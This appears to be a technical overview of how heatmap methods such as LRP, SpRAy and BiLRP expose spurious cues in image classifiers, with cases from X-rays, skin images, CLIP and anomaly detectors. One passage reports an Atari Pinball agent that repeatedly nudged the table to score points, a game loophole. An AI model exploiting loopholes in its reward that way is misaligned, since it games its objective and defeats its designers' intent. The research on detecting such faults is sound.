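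Lapuschkin and colleagues used a broader version of that approach, which needs no suspected cue. Using the boxes that PASCAL VOC supplies around objects, they averaged the relevance of pixels with positive relevance outside the boxes and divided it by the same average inside them. A higher ratio means that a model relies more on the surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had higher ratios than the neural network for most classes, and its ratio for boats was especially high because it relied on the water. The neural network's highest ratios were for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear in the same pictures. Responding to a table raises a chair detector's ratio even when the picture has no tag.

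An average over a whole class can hide a cue that appears in only some of its pictures. For some aeroplane pictures, the neural network used the edge of the picture as well as the aircraft, although its low ratio for the class seemed to show that it relied on the aircraft.

### Clustering the heatmaps with SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane cue with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group instead of thousands of heatmaps. The method has five steps.

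The experimenters made an LRP heatmap for every test picture of a class. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, notes that integrated gradients or other methods could produce the maps instead. Its version of SpRAy also normalises each map, so that a picture with a high score does not look unusual just because all its relevances are large.

Each relevance map was shrunk to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. This gave all maps the same shape and sped up the clustering. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 led to the same conclusions.

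For each map, the program finds the k most similar maps, where k is the logarithm of the total number of maps. It links two maps if either is among the other's k most similar. It records the links in a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair.

**Reading the gaps between eigenvalues.** The program computes the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, and its eigenvalues. D is a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some list of values v, one per map and not all zero, satisfies Lv = λv. For each map, Lv adds up the differences between that map's value and the values of the maps linked to it. If a group of maps has no links to the rest, giving every map in the group the value 1 and every other map 0 makes all these differences zero, so λ = 0. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of completely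 separate groups.

For example, suppose six maps form two groups of three, and each map is linked only to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two groups. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. All six maps are now connected, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two clumps. The eigengap shrinks as the groups overlap more, and eventually disappears. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which let them compare classes with different numbers of pictures, but they interpreted its eigenvalues the same way.

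A standard clustering algorithm assigns each heatmap to a group, and a method such as t-SNE can plot them as points on a plane, with similar ones close together. A person then examines the images and their heatmaps to decide what each group has in common. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applied SpRAy to brain scans, also computed an average heatmap for each group.

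For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, clear gaps followed the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a tag in a portrait-format picture
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of a riding event
- detecting a tag in a landscape-format picture

The tag appears in two clusters, probably because the clustering compares maps cell by cell and the tag's position depends on the picture's format. The number of clusters therefore doesn't equal the number of cues. The clusters also have no names, so someone still had to recognise the tags and hurdles, although the paper says that SpRAy summarises the strategies without human interaction.

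Clustering the raw photographs did not expose the tags, because it grouped pictures with similar scenes and colours. The neural network's heatmaps formed one connected cluster, as expected from a model that ignores the tag. When the experimenters ranked all 20 classes by eigengap, a measure of how clearly the heatmaps separate into clusters, horses came first for the Fisher vector classifier and sixth for the neural network. A large eigengap can thus point to a class worth inspecting even when its test score looks normal.

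Anders and colleagues show why searching a model's internal activations directly might not work either. They put a 3-by-3-pixel grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, trained a network and looked for unusual activations within that class. This separated pictures with the patch from the others no better than chance (AUC 0.50). In a second dataset, they put the patch on pictures of other things and changed the labels to "airplane", as an attacker might. The same search then separated the pictures perfectly (AUC 1.0). They explain that the attacker's patch is the only evidence for "airplane" in its picture, whereas a spurious cue normally appears beside a real aeroplane and changes the activations much less. They did not run SpRAy on these two datasets, so the experiment gives a reason to look for a better method than searching activations, but doesn't show whether searching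 heatmaps would have done better.

### The border around the aeroplanes

For aeroplanes, the neural network's eigenvalues showed unusually large gaps. One small cluster contained aircraft against a blue sky, with heatmaps that highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. The experimenters had missed this when they earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

The cause was the way the pictures had been prepared. The network accepts only square inputs, so the experimenters shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels, then padded it to a square by repeating its edge pixels. They then cropped the square to its central 227 by 227 pixels. For a 3:2 landscape photograph, padding makes up about a quarter of the resulting input. Most of that padding is smooth and blue when the photograph shows an aircraft in flight.

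To test whether the network used the padding, they made the pictures square in five other ways:

- mirroring the content at the edge of the picture
- cropping to the largest central square
- adding strips of a sky-blue colour taken from a test picture
- adding strips of one random colour per picture
- adding strips of random noise

On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane" compared with repeating the border pixels. Noise lowered it most, followed by random colours, cropping and sky blue. With noise in the strips, the relevance on the border disappeared, while relevance on the original photograph stayed almost the same.

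The drop under noise is weak evidence by itself, because the training images probably contained no strips of noise and the score might drop for many reasons. Comparing the strips is more convincing, because sky blue, random colours and noise all alter the same area of the picture, so each is a control for the others. The score depended on how much the strips resembled a clear sky.

The experimenters also tried the alternatives on pictures without an aeroplane label. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score further, while adding strips of a suitable plain colour raised it, much as pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari did for the horse score. The effect was stronger in about 3,800 landscape pictures, which need strips at the top and bottom, than in about 900 portrait pictures, which need them at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where the top and bottom edges were brighter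 than the sides.

These average changes in score show that the network relied on the border to some extent, but not how often a border would make it detect an aeroplane that isn't there. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the model might produce many false alarms with a camera pointed at an empty sky, though they did not test this. The low ratio of outside to inside relevance suggests that the aircraft remained the main evidence. An inspector who checked only the network's horse heatmaps would have found no problem, but a model that ignores one spurious cue can still use another in a different class.

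### Using SpRAy on a thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by hand is practical for 20 classes but hardly for the 1,000 in ImageNet, so Anders and colleagues scored each class by how well its clusters separate. The score is high when the clusters lie far apart and the heatmaps within each cluster lie close together. Because the right number of clusters is unknown, they averaged the score over several clusterings.

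They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they trained a network on a set in which about 20% of the pictures of that digit had a particular colour and all other pictures were white. The networks were right 98 to 99% of the time on the original white digits. When every validation picture was given the colour used in training, accuracy fell below 30% for the networks trained with a coloured 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9, mostly because they answered with the digit that had been coloured in training. The clusters separated clearly in all five cases.

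The network trained with a coloured 8 also tended to mistake coloured digits for an 8, but its separation score was close to zero. Inserting the colour exposed a cue that the clustering missed. For the digit 1, the score was high, but the colour confused the network comparatively little. So even in this simple experiment, the score doesn't measure how much a network relies on a cue.

On ImageNet, the experimenters examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged by eye whether each contained a suspicious cue. Among the highest 20, the score was a strong indicator of such a cue. In the random and lowest groups, ranking classes by score was close to chance at picking out those with cues. A few of the lowest-scoring classes also contained cues, so a low score doesn't show that a class is free of them.

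A high score also doesn't prove that a cluster reflects a spurious cue. In the class "swimming trunks", the two clusters that separated most clearly showed good examples of swimming trunks. The suspicious cluster, whose pictures all showed men's bare upper bodies, came third, so an inspector who stopped after the first cluster would have missed it.

### How often the clusters recover the right groups

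Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a harder task, identifying which pictures contained a cue, because most of the correction methods in their study require that information. They built small datasets of 1,000 pictures with two classes and a known cue. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the pictures of each class, leaving two rare groups of 10 pictures each. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values of the cue, and only the other class had a rare group of 10. They also used 1,300 real training and validation pictures of ovarian follicles, where the natural correlation between cue and label was weaker.

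The table lists the rare groups with labels and the two less common groups in the follicle pictures. The last column is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Dataset and cue | True size of group | Pictures that SpRAy put in it | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric (opacity of a watermark) | 10 | 30 | 6 |
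| | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Tissue, symmetric (colour cast from the hospital) | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| | 10 | No usable labels | |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles (size) | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| | 114 | 145 | 92 |

For the artificial squares, SpRAy's clusters were nearly perfect. For the smiling faces, it put 30 pictures into a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of them (20%) belonged there. It produced no usable labels for the asymmetric version of the faces, or for either version of a dataset in which hair colour was the label and gender was the cue.

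The models may still have used the cues despite these failures. On new pictures, the model trained on the symmetric smiling faces was right only 7.3% of the time in its worst group, as one would expect if it relied heavily on the watermark. SpRAy's weak result there surprised Delzer and Bender, since a watermark was the original showcase for the method. But all of their pictures had a watermark, which varied only in opacity. The horse tags were either present or absent, so heatmaps could highlight a corner in only some of the pictures. With a watermark in the same corner of every face, the maps can differ there only in the strength and sign of the relevance.

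Delzer and Bender blame the complexity of the cues and the tiny size of the rare groups, but size can't be the whole explanation. In the asymmetric tissue pictures, one class had 250 pictures from each hospital, yet the labels for those two groups were only 71.3% and 64.5% accurate, when guessing would give about 50%. The labels were much better in the other class, which had a rare group of only 10 pictures.

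The table probably overstates how well the method works. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on t-SNE plots and similar pictures. They already knew the cue and still had to try many settings. The most important setting was the network layer at which they took the relevance. An intermediate layer worked best for the squares, and one of the last layers for the other datasets. The readability of the heatmaps was no guide to cluster quality, because readable maps of faces led to poor clusters and untidy maps of squares led to good ones. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not know the cue could have reproduced their results.

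Sometimes the clusters grouped images by a different feature. Several tissue pictures from one hospital had a black bar across them and, by chance, all belonged to the same class. The clusters separated these pictures instead of those with a different colour cast. In the hair-colour dataset, the faces often fell into groups by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they wanted labels for one particular cue. The black bar would have been a useful lead for someone searching for unknown cues, although it would still need an intervention test.

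*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) objects that clustering heatmaps assumes a cue contributes in roughly the same place in every picture. The horse tag supports this objection, since it split into two clusters because of the picture format. A tag at a random position might form no cluster. Using relevance from a deeper layer may help if some neurons there respond to the tag wherever it is, but the inspector then has to choose the layer.

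SpRAy also has no built-in test of whether a pattern could have arisen by chance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points this out and proposes a method that divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by relevance over a whole dataset and compares the rankings across sets of three models. A permutation test then estimates how often random shuffling would produce an equally strong result. This gives firmer evidence that the models' heatmaps differ in a particular block, but the inspector still has to edit that block to find out whether the predictions depend on it.

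## Documented cases in medicine, photographs and pretrained models

Clustering revealed the aeroplane border before anyone suspected it, but researchers have found few cues this way. More often, they already had a reason to be suspicious, such as a poor result at another hospital or a coloured patch in half of the benign pictures, and then used heatmaps to illustrate the cue or help identify it.

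### Marks of origin in chest X-rays

X-rays contain traces of the hospital where they were taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated whether a neural network could exploit these traces in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861 on a mixture of these two sets.

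A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on the mixture. It reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures and 0.733 on the NIH pictures, because knowing the hospital doesn't help rank two pictures from the same place. In Indiana it reached 0.815, no worse than either of those figures. So the network had learned something about pneumonia, but the mixed test set made it look much better than it was.

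To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates were responsible, the researchers trained networks on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
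| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal pneumonia rates raised the AUC at the two hospitals by up to 0.16, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. The networks may have become worse there, but Indiana had only 39 pictures with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals are wide (0.645 to 0.819 in the first row, 0.552 to 0.730 in the third). The evidence that the cue inflates the internal score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it worsens performance elsewhere.

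Heatmaps played only a small part in this study. They came from a separate network trained to identify the hospital, which was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai pictures. The maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians put in the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the experimenters divided each of 100 NIH pictures into 49 cells, an average of about 36 cells per picture were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the tokens would have done little to hide where a picture came from. The maps also show what a network can use to recognise a hospital, which may differ from what the pneumonia network used.

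Training on a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai by whether they came from the wards or the emergency department, and made no mistakes. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

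Early attempts to detect COVID-19 had a more extreme version of the same fault. Developers took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup by combining 112,120 NIH X-rays with 408 from a collection that drew on scientific publications and websites. They built a second dataset from two sources in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer spurious cues.

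The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the sources used in training, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of "positive" do not explain it.

Heatmaps then suggested which cues to test, highlighting the lungs in some pictures but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The experimenters swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative picture, and swapped random patches of the same size as a control. Putting the negative picture's marker in the positive picture lowered the log odds of COVID-19 from 10.00 to 4.37, significantly more than the random swaps did. The odds fell by a factor of about 280, but the predicted probability fell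 only from above 99.99% to about 98.7%, so the answer would stay the same at any ordinary threshold. Moving the shoulders to the top of a picture, which imitated a difference in how the two sources positioned patients, raised the predicted odds.

Testing on data from elsewhere revealed this fault, heatmaps narrowed down the causes, and the swaps confirmed two of them. But testing on outside data can miss cues that work in both datasets. In the Spanish data, 58.1% of the COVID-19 images and 4.7% of the others were taken from front to back, a view often used for patients who cannot stand. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise this view, and the patient's sex, in both datasets. Even an AUC of 0.70 may therefore depend partly on cues unrelated to the lungs.

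### Patches, rulers and tubes

The skin-lesion archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contains a visible spurious cue. Nearly half of its benign pictures show a large coloured patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant pictures do. The patches come from a study of moles in children, according to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025). Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) call them band-aids in *Interpretations are Useful*, while Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) call them colour calibration charts in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*.

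Rieger and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps of a network trained on these pictures, and the maps highlighted the patches. This illustrated a problem that was already known. The test scores do not clearly confirm that the network relied on the patches. Its AUC was 0.93 on all test pictures and 0.87 on those without patches, but the scores fell almost as much, from 0.93 to 0.88, for a network trained only on pictures without patches, which could not have learned to link patches with benign lesions. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) offers a likely reason. The patched pictures consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a model that ignores the patch. That study also found that a standard network did worst on benign pictures without patches. Reliance on patches would produce this result, but the difference in scale could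 contribute to it.

Editing the pictures distinguishes between the two explanations. Nauta and colleagues used a second network to replace the patches in benign test pictures with plausible skin. As a control, they filled similar areas in pictures that had never had a patch, to check that the filling itself did not affect the classifier. They also pasted patches into malignant test pictures and excluded those in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492. The classifier based its benign predictions partly on the patches, and adding patches to malignant pictures significantly increased the number it misdiagnosed. The second result matters more to patients, because a clinic that puts a colour chart in every photograph would also put one beside cancers.

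Rulers are a weaker cue in the same archive. Rieger and colleagues report them in 13% of the 2,282 malignant pictures and 5% of the 19,372 benign ones. Only about 23% of the pictures with a ruler therefore show cancer, compared with 10.5% of all pictures. A network that relied on rulers alone would do badly, but one that also used other features could still raise its cancer score slightly when a ruler appears.

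Treating a disease may also add a spurious cue to the image. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung show the chest tube used to treat it, so a network could learn to detect tubes. They did not test this possibility. Such a network might do well at every hospital that treats the condition the same way, yet miss it in emergency patients who have not received a tube.

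Researchers have begun to run insertion tests on large multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test that adds four purple dots, resembling a dermatologist's pen marks, to synthetic pictures of light and dark skin. The test measures the average change in the model's log probability for "malignant". It places the dots at random, so some may cover the lesion, and skin-coloured dots would be a useful control.

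### Logos and people in ImageNet pictures

The best-known example of a background cue is a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made it faulty on purpose for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, by choosing training pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They then tested whether people who saw the explanations would notice the problem. The example is good evidence that an explanation can help people recognise a planted cue, but it does not show that ordinary training on wolf pictures produces this fault.

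Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found cues that nobody had planted. They studied three foundation models, which are networks trained on large collections so that other developers can build on them. These models turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a developer can train a small classifier on the representations. All three models learned without class labels. CLIP learned by matching pictures with their captions, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins learned to give similar representations to different crops of the same picture.

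Without classes there is no class score to divide among the pixels. The experimenters therefore explained the similarity of two pictures x and x′, computed by multiplying their representations Φ number by number and adding up the products. Their method, BiLRP, runs ordinary LRP on every number in the representation and combines the results:

BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the relevance of each part of one picture by the relevance of each part of the other. The result assigns a share of the similarity to every pair of parts. If a pair of logos gets a large share, the logos account for much of the similarity the network computes between the two pictures.

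When CLIP compared two pictures of garbage trucks, it relied on a text logo in the lower left corner of both. Anders and colleagues had already reported that networks trained with labels relied on such logos in ImageNet's garbage truck class. In pictures of fish, the similarity came mainly from the people holding the fish. CLIP relied on their faces, and SimCLR and BarlowTwins on their bodies.

Kauffmann and colleagues measured the consequences by training classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They added the logo to every truck picture in the test set. They left the fish pictures unedited, but scored those with people separately and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer predicted the kind of fish. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes an ordinary network trained on labels for comparison.

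| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish without people | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 84.2 |

The truck result is convincing. The other models' accuracy hardly changed, so the logo did not make the trucks harder to see. CLIP got 18 more of the 400 pictures wrong, and in 55.1% of all its errors it called another kind of truck a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other models. The network trained with labels lost only 0.6 points of accuracy, although Anders and colleagues had found the cue in networks of that type.

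The evidence from the fish is weaker. Every model scored lower on both the pictures with people and those without than on the full set. That could not happen if the two groups just divided the full set, so the different weighting of the classes must explain part of the drop. BarlowTwins is the clearest case, scoring 5.5 points lower with people than without. The errors also suggest that the people influenced the predictions. When SimCLR and BarlowTwins misclassified a fish in a picture with a person, more than 70% of their answers were one of the six kinds that people most often hold in the original pictures, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels. Painting out the people would be a more direct test.

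### What a classifier inherits

The same study examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. The researchers used its representations to train a COVID-19 classifier on a mixture of NIH X-rays and images from the public collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. On the 140 test images, the accuracy averaged over the two classes was 88.6%. The NIH images were all negative, and the classifier got every one right, but it wrongly labeled 40% of the 25 negative images from the public collection as positive.

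BiLRP showed that the similarity between pairs of positive X-rays came from text on the pictures, and LRP maps of the finished classifier also highlighted the text. Making the BiLRP maps did not require knowing the source of each picture or suspecting a cue, so a heatmap could have found this fault by itself. The false alarms alone do not prove that the text was responsible, because most of the negative training pictures came from the NIH and any visible difference between the sources could have had the same effect. Kauffmann and colleagues do not report swapping or removing the text, which DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers.

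Pretrained models' reliance on spurious cues has been attributed more to how the models learn than to flaws in the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption, so training strengthens its response to them. SimCLR and BarlowTwins are trained to recognise two crops of one picture as related, and a person in the middle of the picture is a sufficient cue.

BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, warns that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to all the specialised models built on it. The COVID-19 classifier's score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training pictures plus a constant, f(x) = Σ_i α_i Φ(x)·Φ(x_i) + θ, so whatever makes two pictures similar can also influence the diagnosis. The weights α_i depend on the developer's own data, and if logos are equally common in every class there, the classifier is unlikely to rely on them. If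 the foundation model responds weakly to fish, the problem is harder to correct, because a small classifier cannot recover details that the representation has lost. A developer who starts from a foundation model therefore still has to check the finished classifier on data from the new task.

The same concern applies to tissue images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* cites research showing that pathology foundation models encode differences between scanners and in how laboratories prepare tissue, and that this can severely reduce the accuracy of diagnoses based on the models. Traces of these differences can cover the whole image, unlike a tag.

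### Anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what normal pictures look like and flags those that differ. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) designed one that produces a heatmap and sums its values to get the anomaly score. To test whether the detector would be misled by the horse tag, they trained it with ImageNet pictures as normal and PASCAL VOC horses as anomalies. In some pictures the heatmaps highlighted the tag, and in others they highlighted bars, grids and fences, often more strongly than the horse.

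The experimenters were looking for a cue they knew about, and they report no test in which they removed it. This one-class detector was trained with labels showing which pictures were anomalies, though people often describe such detectors as learning without labels. The result shows that a second type of model can respond to the tag, but it provides little evidence about learning from unlabelled data.

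Kauffmann and colleagues found a less obvious fault in a detector of manufacturing defects. The detector compares each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of defect-free products and scores it by how much it differs from the most similar ones. The LRP maps mostly highlighted the defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. To investigate the background relevance, they added a step that converts the picture into patterns of coarse and fine detail and back again, which leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP divide the relevance by fineness as well as by position. The background relevance came mostly from the finest detail, such as specks and wood grain.

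They then replaced the program that shrinks the pictures with one that smooths out fine detail. The detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, although the pictures had become cleaner. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85 on average and from 0.89 to 0.64 for toothbrushes. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.

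In a toy example, specks add 6 points to every picture's score, a defect adds 5, and the alarm threshold is 9. A defective product scores 11 and sets off the alarm, but once smoothing removes the specks, it scores 5 and passes. Sound products have specks too, so the specks need not be linked to the label, and this is a Clever Hans predictor only in a loose sense. Lowering the threshold to 3 would solve the problem in the toy example. A new threshold might also recover some of the performance the real detector lost, so it is worth trying before concluding that the model itself is at fault.

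### A loophole in a game

Lapuschkin and colleagues also describe a network that learned to play Atari Pinball. It moved the ball close to a switch that scores points, then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled over the switch repeatedly. The simulation allowed this, but a real machine would probably have ended the turn. Nudging earned points under the rules of the game, so the network was not using a cue that merely happened to accompany a high score. This makes the case different from the horse tag, although people sometimes list the two together. The remedy here is to change the rules or the reward, whereas a model that relies on a tag needs different training data or a correction to the model.

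## When a heatmap misses the cue or misleads its reader

In most of the documented cases, researchers had some idea of what to look for and had pictures that contained the cue. An inspector with neither can look through hundreds of sensible heatmaps and approve a faulty model. An inspector can also wrongly fault a model for relying on a tag, because some heatmap methods highlight the tag even when the model ignores it.

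### Cues missing from the inspected pictures

People often receive a trained model without its training data. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes a case in which someone trains a classifier on horse pictures with a copyright tag and passes it to a user whose pictures have no tags. The predictions are right and the heatmaps highlight the horses, so the user accepts the model, even though it will label a tagged cat "horse".

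The heatmaps in this case are correct, but a tag that isn't in a picture can't receive a share of that picture's score. In the two-input network from the earlier LRP example, an untagged horse scores 2 points, and LRP correctly assigns both to the shape, even though adding a tag would raise the score by 5. An expert's agreement with the maps therefore covers only the kinds of picture the expert inspected. SpRAy doesn't help either, because no cluster can form around a cue that never appears.

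A cue that is present but rare raises a milder version of the problem. A fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures have a tag, so a random sample of 20 would include no tagged pictures only about 1% of the time. If only 1% had a tag, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time, and an inspector would need to look at about 300 to reduce that to 5%.

A heatmap can fail to reveal that a network has learned a cue when the cue is missing from the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on three sets of cat and dog pictures. In the first set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, always in the same place. In the second, half of each class had watermarks, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first set learned the cue, and their AUC fell from 0.92 on new pictures with the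 same mix to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. In that first set, a missing watermark is evidence for "cat", so a map could highlight the place where it would have been. But on pictures without a watermark, that place received about average relevance in all three groups of networks, so the maps did not reveal which ones had learned the cue.

A cue that a heatmap misses may be easier to find in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network that learned to tell sheep from cows with the help of a planted red patch. The network mistook a sheep for a cow in a test picture without the patch, so a Grad-CAM map of that picture could not show the patch. The most influential training picture was of another sheep, and a map of its influence highlighted the patch. This method requires access to the training pictures, which Linhardt and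 colleagues' user doesn't have.

That user can still paste tags, borders and other likely cues into pictures that lack them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect with a spurious score, the share of pictures that switch to the label linked to a cue when that cue is added. The test uses only pictures that lack the cue and that the model does not already assign to that label. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as relying on the cue if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue and label they tested. The score covers only cues that someone has thought of. Linhardt and colleagues' remedy, explanation-guided exposure minimisation, weakens the model's response to features that the user's pictures don't activate.

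### Cues that have no location

A heatmap assigns relevance to parts of an image, but a colour cast or change in brightness affects every pixel. Gender is also hard to locate in a photograph of a face, because it involves hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup, as Delzer and Bender note. If a classifier for blond hair used gender, its maps might still highlight the hair, where an expert would want to see relevance.

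Singla and Feizi (2021) acknowledge this limit in *Salient ImageNet*, where they searched for spurious cues in 232 ImageNet classes. For each class, they picked the five neurons near the output that contributed most. They showed crowd workers the pictures that activated each neuron most, along with heatmaps and altered copies that activated it even more. The workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 neurons responded to the background or a separate object. Singla and Feizi warn that the method might not work for non-spatial signals such as gender or race, which neither the heatmaps nor the altered copies can display. We can therefore learn little about such cues from the count of 160.

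Even a cue with a definite location can overlap with the object. One of their heatmaps covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered picture, in which the wires became more prominent, showed that the neuron responded to the wires. When the cue and the object occupy separate regions, adding noise to each region can test how much the network relies on it. For the class "drake", adding noise to any of the spurious regions lowered a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding it to any part of the duck lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

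Adebayo and colleagues measured how much harder a subtle cue is to see in a heatmap. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog pictures in which one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Across four gradient-based methods and the three tasks, similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The blur has a location that a heatmap could mark, so part of the difficulty may be that blurred areas contain few edges. The size of the gap is uncertain because another table in the appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for the hand X-rays with blur, apparently for the same comparison.

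One possible remedy is to represent the picture so that the cue has its own component. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for fine detail in their study of defect detectors. Clark and colleagues tried it for brightness, using 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. They split each picture into hue, lightness and saturation, so that relevance could be assigned to lightness separately. Then they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this set reached an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when brightness no longer correlated with the label.

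For four of the five methods, the share of relevance on lightness depended mainly on the test picture, rising for bright pictures and falling for dark ones whether or not the network had learned to use brightness. The exception was deconvolution, an older method related to the gradient. It gave lightness more relevance only when the network had learned the cue, and did so for both dark and bright pictures. Giving a cue its own channel therefore won't reveal whether the network uses it if the method responds mostly to the values in that channel.

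Brightening, darkening or recolouring the whole picture directly tests whether a model relies on overall brightness or colour. Gender is much harder to edit without changing other things, so comparing accuracy between groups makes more sense, and it works even when the cue isn't confined to one part of the picture.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

A map can look convincing because it traces the object in the picture, even if it reflects little of what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a network to memorise training pictures whose labels have been shuffled. This network reaches over 95% accuracy on those pictures but only chance accuracy on new ones,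 and a useful method should give it clearly different maps from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still looks plausible |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Outline stays, signs become random | Outline stays, signs change |

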